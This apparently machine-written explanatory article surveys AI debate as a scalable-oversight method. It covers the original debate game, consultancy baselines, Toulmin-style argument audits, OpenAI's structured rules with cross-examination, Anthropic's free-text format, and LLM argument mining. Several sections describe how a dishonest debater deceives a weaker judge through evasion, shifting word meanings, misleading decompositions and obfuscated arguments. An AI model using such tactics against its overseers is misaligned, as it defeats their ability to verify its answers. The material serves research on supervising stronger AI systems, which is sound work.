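# Checking the Arguments of AI Debaters: Claims, Evidence and Warrants

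## What there is to check in an AI debater's argument

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a judge. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and is usually less capable than the debaters. The judge picks a winner from their arguments, and researchers use the verdict to assess the debaters or to reward them in training. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

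If a debater can convince the judge with a bad argument, training rewards the debater for making bad arguments. So someone has to be able to tell whether an argument is good, which involves several tasks that are easy to confuse.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the method as a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
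3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge's instructions can simply be to pick whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". After training, nobody has to run the debate. A system that has learned to play well can state its answer and stop.

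The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent will expose any lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others. They support it with one small experiment and an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect play settles questions far beyond what the judge could check alone.

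In the experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when given random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could instead adapt the lie during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games. The liar could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, whereas debaters using ordinary language can make up evidence.

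"AI Safety via Debate" uses a simple example to show how a debate in words should go. Someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because it thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned the passport.

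The hope is that a dispute narrows in this way to a statement the judge can decide. The debate follows one line of argument, so nobody lists the beaches or compares the average temperatures. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's points, even if it leaves the others unanswered, which would be penalized in competitive debating between people. In a plain-language account of the proposal, OpenAI, where the three authors worked, compared the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and conceded that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts.

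In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments assign the sides instead, which forces one debater to defend a wrong answer. In another version, proposer-critic debate, one debater proposes an answer and argues for it, and the other assesses that answer and may agree or disagree with it.

### Consultancy, or debate without the opponent

Comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer before the judge and nobody opposes it, shows what the opponent contributes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. In its version, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

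They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

The experts were people, many of them from a university debate team, who argued about short stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, while the honest debater had made a mistake in 46% of the debates they got wrong. More skilled debaters should make such mistakes less often. However, when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

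Two variants of consultancy help show what an opponent adds. In open consultancy, the model defends its own answer, so it isn't handicapped by having to argue for one it would reject. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that, compared with this baseline, a critic improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In double consultancy, the judge reads speeches for both answers side by side, but neither speaker replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that comparing this with a real debate measures the value of refutation.

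*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test with human judges. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading an exchange. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The gain from debate is real but modest. The two groups started ten points apart, and 57.6% is not far above chance when there are two possible answers. Results were mixed when weaker AI models served as judges.

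All these figures measure how often the judge's verdicts match known answers. A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and accuracy alone does not show whether this has happened. Judging the reasons requires examining the argument itself.

### The parts of an argument

The usual tool for this comes from *The Uses of Argument* (1958) by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. He replaced the logicians' division of arguments into premises and conclusions with six parts, based on the questions a challenger might ask. Verheij (2009) recounts two of these questions in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. A challenger who asks "What have you got to go on?" wants the grounds, or evidence. One who asks "How do you get there?" wants the warrant, the rule meant to connect the evidence to the claim.

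Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, which describes a tool for people and language models to edit arguments together, illustrate the six parts with a city that is debating protected bike lanes:

| Part | Its job | In the bike-lane argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the speaker wants accepted | The city should add protected bike lanes |
| Grounds | The evidence for the claim | Streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries |
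| Warrant | The rule that makes the evidence count | Safer infrastructure reduces crash risk for cyclists |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | Transportation safety studies and design guidelines |
| Qualifier | A limit on the claim's strength or scope | Especially on busy urban corridors |
| Rebuttal | A condition under which the claim may fail | Not where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access |

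A reader can accept every injury figure here and still reject the argument. Perhaps the city built its first protected lanes on streets that already had little traffic. The figures would still be true, but they would no longer give much reason to think that the lanes prevented injuries. A fact like this, which removes the evidence's support for the claim without making the evidence false, is called an undercutter. A debater could not answer this objection by citing more injury figures from the same quiet streets.

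The example also shows that a warrant can be hard to identify. Almost everyone would accept the rule that safer infrastructure reduces crash risk. But the step from the injury figures needs a stronger rule, roughly that if streets with some feature have fewer injuries, the feature is the reason, and that is not true in general.

In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock (2002) treats a warrant as a rule that licenses a step in an argument, rather than an unstated premise, and argues that there is usually no single correct answer to which warrant an argument assumes. For example, the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal, could rely on several rules, such as that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or that anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing should be. A checker needs to know whether any rule that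 would license the step is well established. This is often manageable. In a random sample of 50 arguments from books in a university library, Hitchcock had trouble stating such a rule for only one.

### Four questions for an audit

Longer arguments add another layer. A debater will often divide its main claim into sub-claims, each with evidence of its own, and then treat the main claim as settled once they all hold. That gives an audit four things to ask:

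- Is the evidence real?
- Does the evidence support the claim it is offered for?
- Do the sub-claims, taken together, settle the main claim?
- Is the final answer right?

An argument can fail on any of the first three counts and still reach the right answer. Suppose the question is whether new protected lanes on Mill Street reduced injuries to cyclists, and that they did. One debater answers yes and cites a hospital study that nobody carried out. Another answers yes and quotes real police counts of twelve injuries in the year before the lanes and seven in the year after, but does not mention that roadworks closed the street for five months of the second year.

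A more careful debater argues that injuries per thousand rides fell on Mill Street and that the police recorded injuries in the same way in both years. Both sub-claims are true and well supported, but neither rules out the possibility that injuries might have fallen just as much all over the city, for example because of a new speed limit. All three debaters gave the right answer, so a judge who scored only answers would reward them equally.

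An argument can also have real evidence and good steps but reach a wrong answer. In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and so Harry is presumably a British subject. The evidence is genuine and the nationality statutes back the warrant, but the conclusion may be false if both of Harry's parents were aliens. Real evidence and good steps guarantee a right answer only where the warrants have no exceptions, as in a mathematical proof.

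A judge can also check an inference without being able to check its premises. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof that has narrowed to one inference. Both debaters accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that this conclusion follows from what both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can reliably make such judgments when the vocabulary is unfamiliar.

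How much a flaw matters depends on how the sub-claims combine. If the main claim needs every sub-claim to hold, one false sub-claim is enough to defeat it, and the rule that one exposed flaw decides a debate makes sense. If the claim rests on several weak pieces of evidence that each support it, losing one may change little. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They add that experiments would be needed to show whether people can judge arguments of this kind.

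Judges need to check the argument because debate is meant for questions whose answers they do not know. Researchers can score answers in an experiment because they chose questions with known solutions. Outside experiments, the judge has to rely mostly on the argument. Finding a fault in it shows only that this argument fails to establish the answer, which may still be right.

### The argument a debater presents and the reasoning behind it

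An argument that passes every check may still not reflect how the debater reached its answer. A language model can give a plausible explanation that leaves out whatever influenced its answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) assume this and ask when it does not matter. They use the term "verifiability without transparency" for the case in which a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or its supporting steps, without seeing the model's internal state or reconstructing how it produced the answer.

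In their main example, which has the form of a consultancy, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organizer lists all *J* requirements the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker appears in two overlapping sessions. The organizer then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, the organizer will draw a violated requirement with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says, so a passed check is evidence for the model's claim.

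People make mistakes, so let *c* be the probability that the organizer carries out a check correctly. A faulty schedule then passes any one check with probability at most 1 − *c*/*J*. The organizer multiplies these bounds as checks pass, and accepts the schedule once the product is no greater than the risk of false acceptance chosen in advance. If any check fails, the organizer rejects the schedule.

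The method can be sound and still be useless to the person who has to apply it. With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and a tolerated risk of 5%, each check has a bound of 0.991, so it takes 332 passed checks to bring the bound on the risk below 5%. An organizer willing to do only 20 checks would still face a bound of about 83%.

Checking can work without transparency if the claim is definitely true or false and stays fixed during the review, each check has a known chance of exposing a falsehood however the model answers, and a person can reliably carry out enough of the checks. For true claims to be accepted, the model must also usually supply what the checker asks for. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantees from these assumptions but have not tested whether human reviewers meet them.

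The schedule is easy to check. The organizer's list is complete, so the sub-claims are certain to settle the main claim, and the records are fixed, so the model cannot invent evidence. The checker only has to compare times. When a debater argues in ordinary prose, the sub-claims usually might not settle the main claim, and the debater could invent evidence.

Without such checks, a questioner can accept a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku did fairly well, accepting 101 of 151 correct initial answers unchanged and only 7 of 47 wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

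Checking the presented argument also can't answer questions about the debater itself, such as whether it believed what it said or knew of an objection and kept quiet. To answer those, one would want access to its private reasoning. Irving and colleagues considered letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". A debater that has seen its opponent lie still needs an argument that the judge can check.

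## Making debaters state their claims in a form that can be challenged

An honest debater can expose a flaw only if its opponent has said something definite enough to be wrong. In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people, who stood in for future AI systems, and found that a dishonest debater writing free text could often avoid making such definite claims. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters did this and what rules the researchers wrote to stop them. Most of the rules counter a particular trick, and some of them made new tricks possible.

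### How free-text debates went wrong

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did. One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. A judge who found the physics confusing had to choose between them.

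At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen nothing, or who had seen a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush. But debates still didn't work reliably when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

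So the team stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and set a fixed target of more than 90% judge accuracy, with judges taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team reasoned that honesty has a systematic advantage in theoretical models of debate, so judges should almost always be right if real debates worked the same way. A fixed target is also quicker to test. This one is demanding, since the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues later reported for debates about short stories would have missed it.

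The most common problem was evasion. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and posed a new question. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or complained that they were badly specified. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered, and the two sides often ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

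A dishonest debater could also control how everyone thought about the problem by breaking the question down in the wrong way and then filling in the parts with true statements. In the argument from injuries per thousand rides on Mill Street, for example, both sub-claims are true, but someone who thinks only about them will never ask what happened in the rest of the city. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking a framework like this than when they presented their own case.

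### The rules

The team's answer was to make both debaters lay out their claims, and then to narrow the debate to one of them. A round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of the claim they are defending and two to four sub-claims, all within 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can target one sub-claim or the structure of the whole argument.
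3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to its argument. If it concedes, the objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of a new round, with one debater defending the claim and the other defending the objection.
5. Each new round uses up one level of a depth limit. When no levels remain, or no challenged objections do, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

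The debaters write simultaneously, so neither gains from going first or last. Both must make their own argument and both can attack the other's, so the honest debater is never limited to criticizing its opponent's framework. Objections can also target an argument's structure, which lets the honest debater answer a flawed argument even when every statement in it is true. In the Mill Street example, it would accept both sub-claims and object that injuries might have fallen just as much elsewhere. If the other side concedes, the judge sees that the sub-claims don't establish the conclusion; otherwise, the debaters argue about that objection in the next round.

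The rules do not specify how to choose the objection for the next round. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose it, because a protocol that works under that condition should also work when someone neutral chooses.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone, using the earlier rounds as context. To save space, debaters can number pieces of text and write, for example, "(3) implies (4)". The judge can trust that each number refers to the text the debater says it does.

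Judges must also assume that one of the debaters is perfectly honest. A debater caught lying should therefore lose, and the judge can take anything both debaters agree on as true. This spares the judge from having to weigh two long cases on a subject it doesn't understand. The assumption may well be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy, however the judge would decide between two liars, as long as the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

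Before debaters have learned to play well, a judge that reliably rewards only complete honesty gives them nothing for becoming somewhat less dishonest, so training may never find the honest strategy. Both debaters can also be wrong without either lying. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Elasky and Nakasako report a test in which two GPT-5 debaters each proposed their own solution to a coding problem. The judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it read no transcript, 39% when it read separate speeches for the two solutions, and 90% when it read a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was correct in 11% of debates, compared with 62% after separate speeches. A judge told to assume that one side is honest would have even less reason to reject both.

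Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure that the judge is told to draw the wrong conclusion from concessions. If a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge is supposed to assume that it would probably have accepted each of those objections after a debate. But suppose the dishonest debater currently has a 10% chance of winning. It should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater should fight that objection only if it is more likely to win by fighting than by conceding. So debaters will sometimes concede bad objections because conceding gives them a better chance of winning, and the judge can't infer much from a concession. What the judge should infer depends on how debaters decide what to concede, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to infer. The team had not worked out a rule that fits both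 the debaters' choices and the judge's inferences.

### Nine primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with an easily checked question. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, but there are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
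| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

To reach a total of nine, the dishonest debater has to add an extra prime to one of the counts. It can give the correct count of four for 11 to 20 and claim that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects to the count of five, which becomes the subject of the second round.

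Now the dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10. It can say that there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Both statements sound right, but together they count 5 twice. The trick works only as long as nobody asks whether "between" includes the endpoints.

The honest debater asks, and the dishonest debater answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. This excludes 5 from the upper range, so the claim that the range contains two primes is false. If the dishonest debater had included 5 in both ranges, both sub-claims would have been true, but they would not have added up to five different primes. The honest debater would then have objected to the structure of the argument. The dishonest debater loses either way, but the honest debater has to know which definition is being used before it can choose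 the right objection.

In the last round, the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime number from 6 to 10.

### Ambiguous claims

In the physics debates, the dishonest debater could often keep using both definitions. Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, and concludes Y. But X is ambiguous between X1, which is true but does not imply Y, and X2, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent says that X is false, the debater says it meant X1. If the opponent accepts X but denies that Y follows, the debater says it meant X2. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

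In one example, an iceberg with a large air bubble in it floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The word "displacement" is ambiguous here. If it means the space that the ice alone takes up below the waterline, it does increase, because the ice sinks. But water now fills the space where the air was, so the level in the tub need not change. If it means the space taken up by the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but no such increase occurs.

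A debater with enough room can explain this to a judge, but it is hard to do in 250 characters, about 40 words. The honest debater would have to say that its opponent used one meaning in this round and needed another in an earlier one, and the judge may not be sure what displacement is. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations sometimes worked, but not reliably. They also list other ways to read the phrase. It might refer to the air that the iceberg displaces as well as the water, and "weight" is ambiguous because the surrounding air very slightly buoys up the iceberg.

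The judge can't simply punish vagueness, because the honest debater has the same 40-word limit and will be vague too. Narrowing the debate to a small piece of the argument makes the judge's decision easier, but it makes the vagueness worse, because much of what fixed the piece's meaning was in the rest of the argument.

### Cross-examination

The team therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater asks a copy of its opponent about something the opponent wrote earlier. The copy is from the moment when the opponent wrote the text, so it answers without seeing the later debate and can't tailor its answer to what would help. The question and answer are limited to 200 characters each. The exchange happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless the questioner quotes it.

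In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference from that to the water spilling over. If the copy says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes rather than sinking. If the copy won't say, the honest debater can rephrase the question to address its complaint, and then quote the evasion to the judge.

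A dishonest debater could still answer one way before the debate reaches the crucial point and another way afterwards, but the judge can then compare the two answers. Since the copies cannot communicate with one another, a debater can only be sure of staying consistent by settling on a meaning from the start, and the honest debater then knows where to attack. A debater could also decline to say whether a statement is true, but it will then find it hard to rely on that statement later.

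Questioners may put the same question to a copy of a debater several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer they like. Even occasional inconsistency is therefore dangerous, because a debater that gives a conflicting answer one time in ten has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. An honest debater that words its answers carelessly faces the same risk, so the rule rewards consistency as well as honesty.

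In cross-examination, the questioner has to predict roughly how its opponent would answer, or it cannot plan its attack. Barnes and colleagues assume that it can, because both debaters are copies of the same model. But two copies working on opposite sides of a question may each concentrate on their own side and learn little about the other.

Barnes and colleagues also think that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own, and expect that this could make training unstable. A debater does better when its opponent can't predict its answers but its own copies give the same ones. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose if they choose different moves. The teammates have no secret way to coordinate, so whatever lets one predict the other also lets the opponents predict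 both.

People can't be copied, so the experiments needed a substitute. In one version, a debater who gets a surprising answer sends the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent commits to an answer, and the debate continues from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back forever.

The other version, which the team had not tested, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room. A debater who suspects that its opponent has changed its story can call in the opponent's partner, who reads the debate only up to the relevant point and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the person who had not read the rest. A correct guess wins the debate. A reader of the post pointed out that a team that expects to lose anyway has good reason to call for this, since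 a blind guess is right half the time.

### What cross-examination adds in theory

Barnes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for cross-examination. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate one after another, which takes only enough memory to hold one transcript.

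Suppose a dishonest debater lies about the result of a computation of about a billion steps. The honest debater asks it to state the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. The start is right and the end is wrong, so at least one half must contain a mistake. The honest debater challenges a half that contains one, asks for the memory at its midpoint, and repeats the process. After 30 rounds, only one step remains, and the judge can check it.

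This only works if the judge can read the whole memory. If the memory is too large, the dishonest debater can give only a rough description of the midpoint, which might fit one exact state when the opponent attacks the first half and a different one when the opponent attacks the second. In the first round, one question about a place where the two states differ settles which one the debater means. A few rounds later, the descriptions of the start, middle and end are all vague, and there can be so many ways to read them that no feasible number of questions will show which half is wrong.

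With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from the beginning of the debate, for any single digit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which half of the computation the debate will turn to, so it can't adapt its answer. If it usually gives the same answer to the same question, its answers together amount to a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes it down. The honest debater finds the wrong step in this record and steers the debate toward it. A single step involves only a few digits, so the judge can see that it is wrong if the dishonest debater sticks to the record. If the dishonest debater departs from the record, the honest debater quotes the copy.

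In this way debate can handle a larger class of problems, called NEXP. Roughly, these are problems for which a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer could check, though the proof and the time needed to check it may both be astronomically long. The judge could rule on such a proof after seeing a tiny part of it.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which can find the wrong step in any record. Real debaters can't always do this, and under these rules an argument stands if the opponent fails to show a flaw in it. An obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, can therefore stand. Barnes and colleagues named this as the next problem to work on. Cross-examination also seemed to them to help in their physics debates, but they give no accuracy figures for the finished rules, so it is unclear how close the rules came to the 90%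 target.

### The case for free text

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan reports on work under an agenda developed by researchers at Anthropic and New York University. The debate format drops nearly everything that the OpenAI rules added. The two debaters and the judge produce a single transcript with no tree of claims, and the judge evaluates the whole argument instead of looking for one decisive point.

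This is preferable partly because it should be less brittle. Under the OpenAI rules, the whole debate depends on the last round, so if the judge misunderstands one narrow claim about displacement, the strength of the rest of the honest debater's case doesn't matter.

Barnes and colleagues came across a case where this might have mattered when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She had a simple reason to think that it must if there is no friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued that one pipe would squirt farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. A judge comparing the two cases as wholes might well have sided with the simple one. The team did not want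 to rely on that, because it thought that judging the overall strength of two large arguments was less likely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

Free text also leaves the norms of debate open. In the Anthropic plan, the debaters learn through training what convinces the judge. The judge practises on questions whose answers the experimenters know, and learns which norms help it to be right. It might learn by itself to hold an ignored question against a debater. Learning norms this way seems attractive given what happened at OpenAI, where narrowing the debate made ambiguity worse and the team had to add another rule to handle it. But a judge can learn only from the tricks that debaters try during its training, and it may not recognize a new one.

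The judge may also leave a debate undecided if neither side has made a complete and convincing case. This gives a dishonest debater less to gain from confusing everyone than under the OpenAI rules, where a claim that nobody managed to refute would count as correct.

The agenda acknowledges that some questions become extremely laborious to resolve, and others may become impossible, because the judge has to follow the entire argument. Michael and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own debates. On some questions, the best play by both sides may produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand, and the debate ends in a stalemate. The OpenAI rules are meant for such questions, since the judge never has to see most of the argument.

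Radhakrishnan tested a simplified version with models based on Claude 2. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a passage that only the debaters could read. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during 50 steps of training. A judge that saw only the question and the answers stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions. The judge did noticeably worse when one debater was much more skilled than the other, though training reduced this effect.

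This is only weak evidence for free-text debate. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so in this test each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's and tried to anticipate the obvious counterarguments, which is close to double consultancy. The problems that Barnes and colleagues found could not have come up, because the debaters had no chance to dodge a question or change the meaning of a word under attack. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) has since studied the limits of the free-text format directly.

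### Which format suits which task

Neither format has been shown to be better in general, and the arguments for them apply to different kinds of questions.

Narrowing the debate makes most sense when the answer depends on a chain of steps that must all hold, as in a calculation or a physics derivation. With a similar idea in mind, Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with one clearly right answer that the debaters could explain and not just look up. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos show exactly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain why.

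Narrowing works less well when the answer rests on several imperfect pieces of evidence. If the case for the lanes on Mill Street drew on police counts, hospital records and a comparison with similar streets, an opponent could win the last round by showing only that the hospital records are incomplete. A judge who reads the whole transcript can decide how much that objection matters. Debaters under the OpenAI rules could avoid the problem by claiming only that the evidence taken together makes the answer likely. But the last round might then be about that claim, and the judge would have to weigh all the evidence after all.

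Some tasks may need neither recursion nor a long exchange. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates about code and logic puzzles, and the judge did about as well. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. Programs can check the answers to these tasks, and a specific criticism may give the judge something to verify. But in the physics debates, a first objection often settled nothing, because the debater could reply that it had meant something else.

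Length limits also involve a trade-off in any format. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debaters that learn from an AI judge's verdicts, limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from exploiting the judge and made training more stable, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. The OpenAI rules allow fewer than 50 words for a whole set of objections. A debater can point out in that space that 5 is in both ranges, but can hardly explain to a beginner why an iceberg can sink lower without raising the water.

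It also matters whether anyone knows the answers to similar questions, because the Anthropic plan requires those answers to train the judge. Without them, there is more reason to rely on rules that let a judge with no special training see when a debater is being evasive.

A debate can also combine the two. Numbered references and cross-examination work without narrowing the debate, so debaters could write freely, question each other's earlier copies and quote the answers in a transcript that the judge reads as a whole. This would help when a debater changes what a word means partway through. The judge would still have to work out which sentences are claims, which are evidence, and what is supposed to support what.

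## Extracting an argument map from free text and scoring it

The OpenAI rules made debaters supply the structure of their arguments themselves. When a debater writes ordinary prose, an auditor has to reconstruct that structure as an argument map, a graph whose nodes are claims and evidence and whose links show which nodes support or attack others. Researchers call this argument mining when it is done automatically. Language models can now do it with much less preparation for each kind of text than earlier programs needed.

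Suppose a debater writes: "The new lanes have made Mill Street safer. Injuries per thousand rides fell after they opened, and the police recorded injuries in the same way in both years." The auditor's work has three steps:

1. Split the text into claims and evidence. The main claim is that the lanes made the street safer. The fall in the injury rate and the unchanged recording are sub-claims, and the passage cites no evidence for either.
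2. Link the pieces. Unchanged recording does not show that the lanes worked. It supports the comparison between the two years, because it answers the objection that the police simply wrote down fewer injuries.
3. Write out the missing warrants. Some rule has to connect "injuries fell after the lanes opened" to "the lanes made the street safer", and the passage doesn't state one.

### How well language models do each step

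There is little evidence on the splitting step. Vink and colleagues' tool, GroundWork, extracts Toulmin's six parts from documents. For their demonstrations they used Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, and they report no accuracy figures for the extraction.

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures for linking. It tested whether models can tell which argument attacks which, using 12 pages from the debate site iDebate, where editors pair each point with a counterpoint that answers it. This gave 152 known attacks among 304 arguments. Six models scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each argument attacked each of the others on its page. The real counterpoints averaged 0.756 and the other arguments 0.382.

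However, the counterpoint written for a point came out as its strongest attacker only 23% of the time, and among the five strongest 67% of the time. The models did much better than chance, since guessing among the roughly 25 arguments on a page would achieve about 4% and 21%. But a map that kept only the strongest attack on each point would usually leave out the counterpoint written for it. Some of these misses may be reasonable, because other arguments on the page can also damage the point.

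The best-known figures on warrants come from *Harnessing Toulmin's Theory for Zero-Shot Argument Explication* (Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor, 2024), which used GPT-4 to lay out arguments according to Toulmin's model. Two experts accepted 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants and 45.5% of human-written ones, according to *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026). The experts could accept a warrant they did not believe, as long as it fully explained the link between reason and claim, was not trivial, and was necessary for the claim to follow.

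A warrant can meet these criteria even if the argument's author never had it in mind, so the 61.7% measures how often GPT-4 could write a plausible connection rather than how often it recovered the author's reasoning. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better.

Mori and colleagues built on this work to score peer reviews of scientific papers. One model writes a warrant for each claim-evidence pair in a review, and another rates how plausible the warrant is. The method averages these ratings, counting claims without evidence as zero, and multiplies the average by the review's length. An older method, SubstanScore, only checks whether each claim has evidence. Mori and colleagues compared both methods' scores with human ratings of how well the reviewers backed up what they wrote, or how objective they were. A correlation of 1 would mean a method ranked the reviews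 exactly as people did.

| Score | Correlation, 50 reviews | Correlation, 509 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SubstanScore | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Random warrant ratings | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Warrant ratings by GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Length of the review alone | 0.77 | 0.33 |

Rating the warrants beats the older method in both collections, but this is weak evidence that the ratings are any good. In the smaller collection, random ratings produce most of the improvement. In the larger one, GPT-5's ratings beat random ones, but counting words works better than either.

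### A warrant nobody offered

An extractor can also add claims that aren't in the text. One reviewer praised a paper for reporting results on another language, citing a large improvement on parsing Japanese. The model supplied the warrant that large gains on Japanese and comparable gains on another language usually mean that a method isn't just exploiting one dataset. The principle is sensible, but the reviewer stated neither it nor the comparable gains.

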